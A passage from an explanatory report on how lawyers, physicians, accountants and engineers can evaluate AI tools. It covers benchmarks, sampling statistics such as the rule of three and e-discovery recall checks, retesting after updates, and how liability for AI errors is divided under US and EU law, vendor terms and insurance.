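Researchers have mostly tested general-purpose models. In *DesignQA* (2024), a team from MIT and the design-software company Autodesk asked models questions about the rulebook of a student racing-car competition, including whether drawings complied with it. The models had trouble finding the relevant rules and recognising components in the drawings. Those models are now several generations old, and a racing-car rulebook is very different from a building code.

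This is a little surprising, because engineering has a good tradition of public tests for ordinary software. Vendors of structural analysis programs publish manuals that compare their results with known solutions, and NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, publishes standard problems for such comparisons. Extending the practice to AI design tools would be fairly easy, though it would be harder for tasks with no single right answer, such as choosing the layout of a bridge.

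Tax work is easier to test because a return has a correct result. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), from the tax-software company Column Tax, gave models all the information they needed to complete a set of simplified American tax returns. The best models calculated fewer than a third of the returns correctly, and their errors often came from misreading tax tables. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is a poor guide to how well current ones perform. The test is worth repeating with each new model, though Column Tax has some commercial interest in the result.

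Auditing tools are harder to evaluate. To measure how often a tool misses fraudulent journal entries, researchers need to know which entries were fraudulent, but the records don't identify undetected fraud. Researchers can plant false entries in a real ledger, but this measures only how well the tool finds the kinds of fraud they thought of.

Better evidence probably exists inside firms. The six largest British audit firms test their tools before use, but they have no duty to publish the results and have a commercial reason not to. The test records that PEGNL requires also stay in the engineer's files. If ten firms test the same retaining-wall program and one finds that it fails in clay, the other nine may never hear of it.

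### Which evidence deserves the most weight

The most valuable evidence is an independent validation or trial of the same version of a tool in a setting like the practitioner's own, because it measures the work she wants done and the people who ran it gain little from a good result. All of these conditions matter. For example, the 2026 study of Epic's second sepsis model is excellent evidence for the four health systems in it and good evidence for similar hospitals, but it is no evidence about the first version, which a hospital might still be running.

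Independent benchmarks of named products rank next. They are better than validations for choosing between products because every product is tested on the same questions, but those questions are more clearly defined than real work, and vendors can decline to take part. Scores for the underlying model rank much lower, since the practitioner uses the whole product.

Specific disclosure by the developer should rank third, ahead of official clearance, even though the developer has an interest in the product and the FDA does not. A practitioner can do more with a detailed account of the training data and test results than with a decision that gives no figures. She can check whether the data included people like her patients, and she can later hold the developer to its numbers. If the developer makes only general claims, clearance is clearly better. If software needs clearance for a purpose and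 lacks it, she should not use it for that purpose, whatever the developer discloses.

Management certificates and security reports are the weakest evidence about a tool's accuracy, although they are the most useful evidence about confidentiality. A practitioner should disregard an accuracy figure in an advertisement unless the vendor explains how it got the figure.

A physician who wants an AI tool to read mammograms can start with evidence near the top of this ranking. A lawyer can start with evidence from the middle if she uses one of the products that agreed to be tested. Most engineers and accountants have to start with the developer's documentation, so their own tests against known answers will often be the best evidence they have.

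## How can a practitioner test a tool before and during use?

Almost any practitioner could run the test in the ABA's Opinion 512. Under the opinion, a lawyer who checks an AI tool's summaries of a sample of contracts and finds them accurate need not check the rest. The opinion does not specify a sample size.

Suppose there are 2,000 contracts and she checks 50 randomly chosen summaries, all of them accurate. If the tool gets a proportion p of the contracts wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen summaries are all accurate is (1 − p)^n. A tool that gets 2% of the contracts wrong, or about 40 of the 2,000, would therefore pass her test with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%.

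### What a clean sample proves

She can also work out which error rates, p, would make a sample of n outputs with no errors unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a procedure.

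| Checks with no errors | Error rate is probably below | Chance of a clean sample if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 36% |
| 60 | 5% | 30% |
| 150 | 2% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.2% |

So if she finds no errors in 50 checks, probably fewer than about 120 of the 2,000 summaries are wrong. "Probably" here means that someone who used this method many times would set the limit too low at most about one time in twenty. The limit is a maximum rather than a best guess, and the true error rate may be far lower. If she finds one error in the 50, the limit rises to about 9%.

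The lawyer should also use whatever else she knows about the tool. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for combining a clean sample with earlier evidence, and warns that using the upper limit to be conservative can backfire in later decisions. If a good independent test found that the same version made errors in 8% of similar contracts, 50 clean checks would be surprising. She should then ask whether her contracts are easier or her checking was too quick.

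### When the rule fails

The sample has to be random. If the lawyer checks the first 50 contracts in a folder sorted by date, she has tested the tool only on the oldest ones. A spreadsheet can pick 50 at random in a minute. The result still applies only to the 2,000 contracts she drew from. O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* lists the rule's requirements as independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability, and the next client's contracts may well have a different probability of error.

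She also has to notice the errors in the outputs she checks. If she catches only half of them, finding none in 60 checks supports the conclusion that the error rate is below 10%, rather than below 5%. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, recommends that people first check a sample without knowing what the software decided, then review the disagreements and log every answer they change. A lawyer working alone can do something similar by reading the contract and writing down its main terms before she opens the summary.

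Finally, the rule counts all errors equally, but missing an unlimited indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses without a cap) is much more serious than getting a postal address wrong. She should decide before the test which mistakes would be serious and count those separately. Otherwise, she may be tempted to decide afterwards that whatever she found was minor.

### Sampling the hard contracts separately

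Errors tend to cluster in difficult material. Suppose 100 of 2,000 contracts are long and heavily negotiated, and the tool gets 20 of them wrong. The other 1,900 follow a standard form, and it gets 19 of those wrong. The overall error rate is about 2%, but a random sample of 50 would include only two or three negotiated contracts on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain no errors.

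If she instead draws 30 from the negotiated contracts alone, the chance of seeing no errors is well under 1%. She can sample the standard contracts separately and report an error rate for each type. If most of the money is also in the negotiated contracts, she should read all 100 of them.

Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Ahmadia and colleagues think a simple random sample is enough for most document reviews, and would stratify only when there is a specific reason to expect groups to differ. A lawyer usually has such a reason, because she knows which contracts people fought over.

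### Omissions, and what litigators have learned about them

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit an important detail. In KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, gave the example of a patient summary that leaves out the word "fever".

American litigators have worked on this problem for more than a decade. Each side must hand over the documents that the other has properly requested, called "responsive" documents, and may have to search millions of documents to find them. Software does the sorting, and somebody has to estimate how many responsive documents it missed.

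Lawyers test a document review by measuring its recall and elusion. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that were responsive, and lawyers estimate it by checking a random sample of the discards, as the court explained in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*.

Low elusion does not guarantee high recall, though the two are easy to confuse. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a review keeps 100,000 of a million documents and discards the rest. Only 5% of the 900,000 discards are responsive, so elusion is low, but the review still misses 45,000 responsive documents. It finds the other 55,000, so its recall is 55%.

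The best-known American protocol for such checks is Gilbert's (2018) order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. When software has assisted the review, the order requires three random samples: 500 documents marked as responsive, 500 that a human reviewer rejected, and 2,000 that the software excluded before anyone read them. A lawyer who knows the case then reviews all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from.

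The parties scale up each result to the size of its group to estimate recall. Under the order, recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but no figure is decisive. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or merely duplicates. A purely human review must pass the same kind of test, with 2,500 documents from the rejected pile.

Sampling only the documents that the software excluded can overstate recall, the share of responsive documents that a review finds. Douglas Forrest, a consultant who has advised plaintiffs, gives an example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Human reviewers mark 250,000 documents as responsive and reject 750,000, and the software excludes four million. A sample of the excluded documents alone gives an estimated recall of 76%. But only 90% of the documents that the reviewers accepted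 are responsive, and so are 40% of those they rejected, which makes actual recall about 37%.

Forrest also cites the law firm Redgrave's June 2026 study of a real regulatory matter. Estimated recall was 100% based on a sample of the discarded documents, but 64% based on a blind expert review of a sample from the whole collection. Ahmadia and two co-authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, so their commercial interest differs from Forrest's. Their article still recommends sampling the whole reviewed collection at the end of most reviews.

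A federal court in New Jersey ordered a drug-pricing defendant to follow the *Broiler Chicken* method in April 2025, but courts have not always required this much. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided June 30, 2026, a magistrate judge in California refused to make LinkedIn disclose further test results for its use of Relativity's generative AI tool. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), she applied the same standards as for older review software. LinkedIn had already made the disclosures that the parties' agreed protocol required, and the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what it produced.

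That second reason is awkward for the other side, because the results it wants are the ones most likely to reveal a deficiency. Two days later another court in the same district required a party to hand over a sample, according to Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer*. LinkedIn itself had people review samples from each category of the tool's decisions (DLA Piper, 2026). New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) attributes LinkedIn's success to that process rather than to the tool.

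Some parties now agree on the tests in advance. *Meet and Confer with Kelly Twigger* describes a protocol with 95% confidence, a margin of error of two percentage points, and checks for hallucination and oversummarisation. In the worst case, that margin requires a sample of about 2,400 documents. Few contract reviews justify a sample that large, but the method works with a sample of any size.

### What a positive result means

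Medicine has its own name for recall: sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom a test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. Prevalence is the share of the group who have the condition. The number a physician usually wants is the positive predictive value, which is the chance that a flagged patient really has it:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

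The answer depends heavily on prevalence, as it did with the sepsis alarms in two hospitals. The following example uses a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two clinics of 1,000 patients each.

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 69% | 16% |
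| Chance that a negative result is right | 97% | 99.8% |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because in the second clinic a program that cleared every patient would be right 98% of the time and miss everyone who was ill. The same arithmetic applies when an auditor looks for fraudulent entries or an engineer looks for cracked welds.

Testing also takes longer when a condition is rare. To support the claim that a tool misses fewer than 5% of cases, a physician must test it on about 60 patients who have the condition, and it must catch all of them. If 2% of patients have the condition, she would have to follow about 3,000 to find those 60. Testing the tool on 60 confirmed cases and 60 healthy patients from past records is quicker. If it catches 54 of the 60 cases, its sensitivity is about 90%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

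A clinician cannot take a tool's positive predictive value from a test set in which half the patients are ill if the illness is rarer in her own clinic. If the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, then 90% of its positive results on that test set will be correct. She needs to recalculate the figure using the prevalence in her clinic. If 2% of her patients have the illness, it falls to about 16%.

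The answers used to check a tool may be doubtful. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, tested two models at Stanford that predict which patients will die within a year, so that clinicians can discuss end-of-life wishes with those patients. Because waiting to see who died would have taken too long, the researchers asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care. If a clinician said no, the researchers treated "high risk" as the correct answer for that patient.

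In general hospital medicine, Stanford's model flagged 69% of the patients whom clinicians considered at risk, and Epic's flagged 20%. When either model flagged someone, clinicians usually agreed, so a physician who looked only at flagged patients would have thought well of both. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of Stanford's model, because its flag was visible in the patient record while clinicians answered the question and Epic's was not. Lu and colleagues also ran Epic's model at a stricter threshold, which reduces the number of patients it flags.

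### Known answers and small changes

A practitioner's own closed files are usually the best source of test cases with known answers. Textbook problems and published cases are easier to find, but the model may reproduce their solutions from its training data. The practitioner should also exclude from the test any files she used to improve her instructions to the tool, because a prompt adjusted until it works on 20 leases will look more accurate on those leases than it is on others.

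A lawyer can test a research tool on a finished matter in which she knows the decisions supporting each side, and count how many the tool finds. This would have revealed that the database was missing an appeal court's decisions, provided that one of her old matters depended on a decision from that court. A test on questions with no adverse authority would not have revealed the gap.

PEGNL requires engineers to test how sensitive a tool is to its inputs, and the method works in any profession. A practitioner can change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of rows in a ledger or a client's name, and check that the answer stays the same. They can also change a detail that should affect it, such as raising a liability cap from $1 million to $10 million. If the tool's summary still reports $1 million, the tool probably didn't take the figure from the document.

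A practitioner can first run the same input several times to see how much the answers vary. KFF Health News reports that an application for finding genetics literature gave different results when a team at Mass General Brigham in Boston asked it the same question repeatedly within a short time. If answers vary that much, one different answer after a change to the input is little evidence that the change caused it. Ahmadia and colleagues note that developers can reduce the variation by making the model always choose its most likely response, but users of a finished product often can't control that setting.

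### When to test again

A test result applies to the combination of model version, instructions, settings and kind of case that the practitioner tested. If the vendor replaces the model, 300 earlier checks that found no errors are direct evidence only about the old one. They still give some reason for optimism about the new one, because vendors generally try to improve their products, but an update can improve performance on most tasks and still make the tool fail at one.

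The easiest way for a practitioner to guard against changes in a tool is to keep a fixed set of perhaps 40 inputs with known answers. She runs the set after every announced update and compares the new answers with the old ones. If the product changes without notice, she can run it every month. She should add new cases from time to time, particularly if the vendor may learn from what she enters.

Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, say radiology departments should reassess a tool after changes in software, scanners, imaging protocols or patients. For a lawyer, equivalent changes would include a new jurisdiction, a new type of contract or a major change in the law. Some checks should simply follow a fixed schedule. KFF Health News reports that a routine check of a University of Pennsylvania model found its predictions of death had become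 seven percentage points worse during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Errors found during ordinary use can also prompt a retest, if the practitioner sets the threshold in advance. Suppose her original test supported an error rate below 1%, and she now checks 20 random outputs a month. If the true rate were 1%, she would find at least one error in about 18% of months, so a single error is a reason to look more closely. She would find two or more in fewer than 2% of months, so two errors should make her stop using the tool and retest it.

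With a sample of 20, though, she could easily miss a moderate decline. If the error rate rose to 5%, she would see two or more errors in only about a quarter of months, so she should also keep a running total. Over six months and 120 checks, she would expect about one error at the old rate and six at the new one.

### What testing costs

Few organisations publish how much time or money they spend on local testing. Lu and colleagues recorded 115 hours of staff time over eight to ten months for their audit of two models. Clinicians said the main obstacles were poor demographic data and lack of access to data. *Machine Learning in Health Care* gives $220,000 as one institution's cost for a tool that identifies patients at high risk of needing dialysis. That figure covers developing the tool and building it into the hospital's systems as well as validating it, so it greatly overstates the cost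 of testing a product someone else built.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed a 2024 survey in which 66% of hospitals using predictive models reported checking most or all of them for accuracy on their own data. About 53% reported monitoring most or all of them after deployment. A third did not check most of their models for accuracy or bias, or monitor them afterwards.

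Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, was much more pessimistic that autumn. He did not know of "a single health system in the U.S." that could do the validation needed, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). Both accounts could be right, because the survey measured whether hospitals evaluated their models, not how well they did so. Money clearly affects whether hospitals can evaluate their models. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports significantly higher rates of local evaluation at well-resourced health systems than at rural hospitals, and *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found that rural providers often lack the staff and infrastructure for it.

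Testing a tool on contracts takes far less time than a hospital audit. If each check takes 20 minutes, 60 checks take 20 hours and 300 take 100 hours, while reading all 2,000 contracts would take about 667. Even the larger test therefore saves the lawyer most of the work. But a sole practitioner who handles 40 contracts a year gains almost nothing from sampling, because she would need more than seven years to reach 300, and the vendor would have changed the tool many times by then. For her, the sensible course is to use the tool for a first look and read every contract herself.

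Awais and Rehman describe a minimum set of checks that a radiology department without data scientists can manage. The department defines what the tool is for, assembles a representative set of local scans, compares the tool's output with radiologists' readings or another accepted standard, and examines the results for each major scanner and setting. Once the tool is in use, the department counts alerts and tracks how often radiologists overrule it. A small accountancy or engineering practice could do most of this with a spreadsheet.

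Practitioners can also share the work of testing. The American College of Radiology runs AI-LAB, which helps departments evaluate models on their own data, and Assess-AI, a registry that monitors how imaging tools perform in use. Hospitals can pay for outside help too. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Changing the Future of Health Care with the Right AI Validating Tools* advertises a product that measures a model's sensitivity, specificity and bias.

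A bar association or engineering regulator could organise a simpler scheme in which sole practitioners pool their checks. If ten practitioners each check 30 randomly chosen summaries and find no errors, their 300 checks are enough to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%. They would have to use the same version of the tool, agree on what counts as an error and do similar work, since a low average could conceal frequent errors on one member's unusual leases. They would only need to exchange counts and descriptions of the errors, so no client's documents would have to leave the office.

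## Does the duty shift legal liability away from developers?

An AI tool will make some mistakes however carefully a professional tests it. The professional's duty to understand the tool does not release the developer from legal liability for harm those mistakes cause, in the United States or the European Union. But the duty can make a claim against the professional easier to prove, and in many American states that can reduce what the developer pays.

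In law and accountancy there is much less liability to shift, because a client who has lost only money can rarely sue the developer.

### What an injured person must prove

A negligence claim against a professional requires a duty of care, a breach of the standard of care and a resulting loss. A written duty to understand AI helps prove the breach. If a physician used a sepsis model on a child without knowing that the developer had tested it only on adults, the family's lawyer could offer the FSMB's policy as evidence that a competent physician would have found this out.

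The policy is optional guidance for medical boards, so it cannot take away a patient's claim against a hospital or a developer. It therefore cannot make physicians "solely liable" for harm from these tools, which was the objection Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, raised in Payne's *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (2024).

An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. A hospital or firm can also be negligent itself, such as by buying a tool without checking it or by ignoring complaints about it. This direct liability matters in American hospitals because many of their physicians are not employees.

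A claim against the developer can also rest on negligence, which means proving that the developer was careless. Under strict product liability, the claimant must show that the product was defective when it left the developer and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove carelessness. Misleading marketing can support a separate claim for fraud.

A client who overpays tax because their accountant relied on a faulty research tool has suffered no physical injury or property damage, so strict liability rarely helps. The client usually has no contract with the vendor either, so the practical option is to sue the accountant, who can then try to recover the money from the vendor under the contract between them.

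### How courts divide the loss

Suppose a patient suffers a $1 million loss, and a jury finds the physician and the developer equally at fault. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole sum from either, and whoever pays can seek a contribution from the other. Under several liability, each pays only $500,000. Many states combine the two rules. In California, for example, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

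Now suppose the developer's lawyer shows the jury a guideline that requires physicians to know a tool's training data, and the jury raises the physician's share of the fault to 70%. Under several liability, the developer then pays $300,000. Its legal duties haven't changed, but the shares have to add up to 100%, so evidence against the physician benefits the developer.

This is the clearest way a professional duty can shift liability in the United States, but it is hard to say how often that happens. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* notes that there is little case law on how to apportion liability when an AI tool injures a patient.

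### Is an AI tool a product?

A developer's first defence against strict liability is often that its software is not a product. According to Hogan Lovells, American courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, particularly if it provides information or advice. Most of the AI tools that professionals use are software of this kind.

The best-known ruling the other way, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, involves a consumer chatbot. A mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who she said had become obsessed with the company's chatbots. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company argued its app was software rather than a tangible good, and that a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case on May 21, 2025. According to the National Law Review, the court treated the chatbot as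 a product because the mother's allegations focused on specific design features.

That ruling is a limited precedent. It only let the claim past the motion-to-dismiss stage, as Edwards, Saxon and Harmon's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains, and the parties settled in January 2026 before any appeal. Developers still dispute that product liability applies to chatbots. OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service" in the ChatGPT cases that a San Francisco court is handling together. Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suited to product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

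The distinction between design and content would be awkward to apply to professional tools. If a tool that summarises medical records drops everything after page 500 without warning, that looks like a design defect. If it reads all 900 pages and misstates one blood test, the developer could argue that the complaint is about content. In both cases, the patient may have died because the physician never saw the correct result.

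### Proving a defect, and the effect of FDA approval

A wrong answer does not prove that a tool is defective. An imaging tool that misses one tumour in ten may still do better than most radiologists. In many states, a patient who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. Showing this usually takes an expert and access to the version the hospital used, which the developer may have replaced long before the trial. Hogan Lovells adds that it may be unclear whether a bad output came from the tool, the way the clinician used it, or both.

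Federal approval can also block a patient's claim against a device maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding device review, pre-empts state-law claims that would impose different or additional safety requirements. The patient can still sue if the maker broke the federal requirements.

Few AI developers can use the pre-emption defence. Most AI medical devices have only 510(k) clearance, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Supreme Court held that this did not pre-empt a claim of defective design, because clearance tests whether a device is equivalent to an existing one rather than whether it is safe. Developers of software outside the FDA's review have no approval to rely on. It seems about right that pre-emption gives developers less protection when the government has done less to check their products.

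### Does a warning to the physician protect the developer?

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which comes from drug litigation, a drug maker can satisfy its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the physician who prescribes the drug. The doctrine assumes that physicians have the knowledge to evaluate the risks, deal directly with the patient and can best tailor the advice, according to Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025).

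Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, distinguish two situations. If the AI assists a clinician, for example by flagging drug interactions in a patient's record, the learned intermediary doctrine may still protect its developer from claims of failure to warn. If a chatbot advises the patient directly, there is no physician between them, so the reason for that protection no longer applies.

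A written duty to understand AI may help developers in the first situation. Since the FSMB expects physicians to understand their tools, a developer can argue that the physician was a learned intermediary. But the doctrine protects only a developer that gave an adequate warning, and the FSMB's policy doesn't give physicians access to training data that the developer withheld. The patient might even use the policy as evidence that the developer knew what physicians needed to be told. Developers of health-record software that stop providing the 31 source attributes after December 28 may find it harder to prove that their warnings were adequate.

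The doctrine does not cover defective design either. It may also be a poor fit for language models, as *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues. When a model produces a fluent but fabricated chain of evidence, a clinician under normal working conditions is less able than the developer to detect it. This is a good objection to applying the doctrine automatically, but it is weaker for a simple drug interaction alert, which the physician can check in a minute.

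Developers may get more help from a related rule, the sophisticated user defence. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer need not warn trained users about a danger that people in their trade should already know. A guideline for all engineers that includes a warning that AI tools can hallucinate is fairly good evidence that engineers should know it. But it would not excuse a developer who kept quiet about a specific flaw, such as a program that miscalculates wind loads on curved roofs. If the injured person is a member of the public rather than the engineer, the developer would also have to show that it reasonably relied on the engineer to deal with the danger.

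### A screening program and a licence agreement

An Alabama case shows how these arguments apply when software contributes to a death. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for a heart check in 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic used a screening program licensed from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff performed the tests, HeartWise entered the data into its software, and the software reported whether each result was normal. A nurse practitioner told Sampson, in substance, that he was healthy. He died 17 days later of a congenital heart condition.

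His widow sued the clinic, its two physicians and HeartWise. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), the Alabama Supreme Court rejected her negligence claim against HeartWise. The licence left "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care" to the clinic, and the court reasoned that interpreting the scans and referring the patient to a specialist were the physicians' responsibility.

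Hogan Lovells cites the case as a sign that contracts can be a useful defence for developers, but the ruling fell short of giving them general immunity. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of its software's protocols, but the widow had not alleged a mistake in either, and her experts had not criticised the program's design. A claimant with evidence that the software had misclassified a scan would have had a much stronger case.

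The widow's own cardiology expert blamed the choice of tool, testifying that HeartWise had built the program to screen people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have used it on a man of 29. Reading the report more carefully could not have corrected that choice. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and physicians, but on procedural grounds, because these defendants had never asked the lower court to dismiss those claims.

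The court still allowed a fraud claim over HeartWise's marketing to go ahead. Its brochure had promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". A developer that tells physicians its tool is only an aid, but tells patients it will find the diagnosis, can lose the legal protection its contract provided.

### Europe's new directive

European law gives developers less room to shift liability to the professional. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* says the directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new release, even if the change came from an update or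 an AI system's continuous learning.

Software counts as a product under the directive, whether the customer installs it or uses it online, and AI providers count as manufacturers. Information does not count as a product, so a developer may argue that a wrong dose on a screen is only information. The patient can answer that the defect is in the software that produced the dose. This seems the better argument, because the directive explicitly covers AI systems and recognises that software can cause damage through its execution.

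A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as when a machine operator loses concentration. It is arguably just as foreseeable that a physician will accept the fortieth alert of a shift without much thought. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. A sepsis alert seems to be such a product.

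Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a banner telling physicians to check every answer would not be enough to protect the developer from liability. But courts also consider who a product is intended for, so the developer could still argue that it designed the tool for trained clinicians. A professional duty to understand AI would give that argument some support.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this much easier than it is in the United States. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer refuses, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent that kind of harm, or if it malfunctioned in an obvious way.

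Another presumption, which could matter most for AI, applies where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. A patient, for example, would not have to explain the inner workings of a neural network. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence.

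The manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced because someone else was also at fault. In the $1 million example, a European patient could recover the whole loss from the developer even if the physician had carelessly accepted the tool's advice. The developer might then claim a contribution from the physician under national law, and a written professional duty could affect the amount, but that dispute would not put the patient's compensation at risk. A contract also cannot limit what the manufacturer owes the patient, so a clause like the one in HeartWise's licence would not reduce it.

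Only individuals can claim, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. They can recover wages lost because of an injury, but not purely financial losses.

Most clients of lawyers and accountants therefore gain nothing from the directive. If an AI tool misses a filing deadline and a client loses a €200,000 claim, the client must rely on contract or negligence law, usually against the lawyer. But if an AI design tool specifies a beam that is too weak and the ceiling collapses and injures a resident, the resident can claim against the tool's developer under the directive.

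Professionals can also become manufacturers under the directive, which includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, or who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. A hospital that builds its own sepsis model, or retrains a vendor's model so heavily that its risks change, could take on the developer's strict liability. Building a tool could therefore shift more liability to a professional organisation than any code of conduct does.

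### What vendor terms say

Contracts between developers and professionals shift liability more directly. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 told users to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, and not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. They limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the fees the user had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's business terms have used a similar limit based on fees.

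An accountant who pays $30 a month could therefore recover at most $360 for an error that cost her client $400,000. She would still owe the client the rest if she had been negligent.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 also prohibit using its services to give tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review output before it reaches consumers in fields such as law and health care. These clauses resemble the professional codes, but they also serve the vendor. A lawyer who skipped the review would have broken both the contract and the conduct rules, and would be in a poor position to blame the company. Vendors revise such terms often, so a firm should keep a copy of the version that applied when it did the work.

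A liability cap does not bind a patient who never agreed to it. Even when a user has agreed to the terms, they may not fully protect the vendor. Etkin and Joralemon report that the product claim in *Garcia* survived the disclaimers in the company's terms of service. But some contracts also require the customer to indemnify the vendor, that is, to repay what the vendor has to pay others. A clinic that signed such a clause could have to pay the developer's share of the loss as well as its own.

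### What insurers cover

Professional indemnity insurance pays for claims over negligent work, normally regardless of which tool the professional used. Some insurers are changing that. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability, worded broadly enough to cover almost any use of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which seldom cover professional mistakes.

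A professional with a policy like Berkley's could owe a client the full loss and recover almost nothing from the vendor or the insurer. She should check for an exclusion before she adopts a tool and each time she renews the policy. English solicitors have better protection, because the SRA sets minimum terms for their compulsory insurance and permits only listed exclusions.

### The Pieces settlement

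In the most relevant government action against a developer, the Texas attorney general pursued Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have deceived the hospitals, and the two sides settled in September 2024.

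No hospital could have confirmed such a low rate by itself. By the rule of three, supporting it would require checking about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries against the patients' records and finding no severe hallucinations.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that for five years it would explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it advertises, or have an independent auditor support the figure. It also had to tell customers about the software's training data, intended purpose, known limitations and potentially harmful uses. The attorney general obtained from one developer much of what the FSMB can only ask for. He used an ordinary consumer protection law, which did not require him to find an injured patient or prove that software is a product.

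### Newer suits and California's AB 316

States are now using similar laws against general-purpose chatbots. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. The attorneys general allege, among other things, that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the same month, claiming that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, alleging that some of its chatbots presented themselves as licensed mental-health professionals.

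A Florida pastor is also suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

In these cases the user dealt with the chatbot directly, so the developers cannot argue that a physician should have checked the answer. A win for the claimants would therefore have little bearing on liability for tools that professionals use, except on the question of whether such software is a product.

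Such suits could even add to professionals' duties. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* predicts that the theories in *Winters v. OpenAI*, another suit over health advice, will expose health care providers to liability too. Etkin and Joralemon argue that once courts treat chatbot advice as a foreseeable risk, a physician who never asks whether a patient has relied on it may fall below the standard of care. They suggest adding a question to the intake form. This would take little effort, but it is too early to say that the law requires it.

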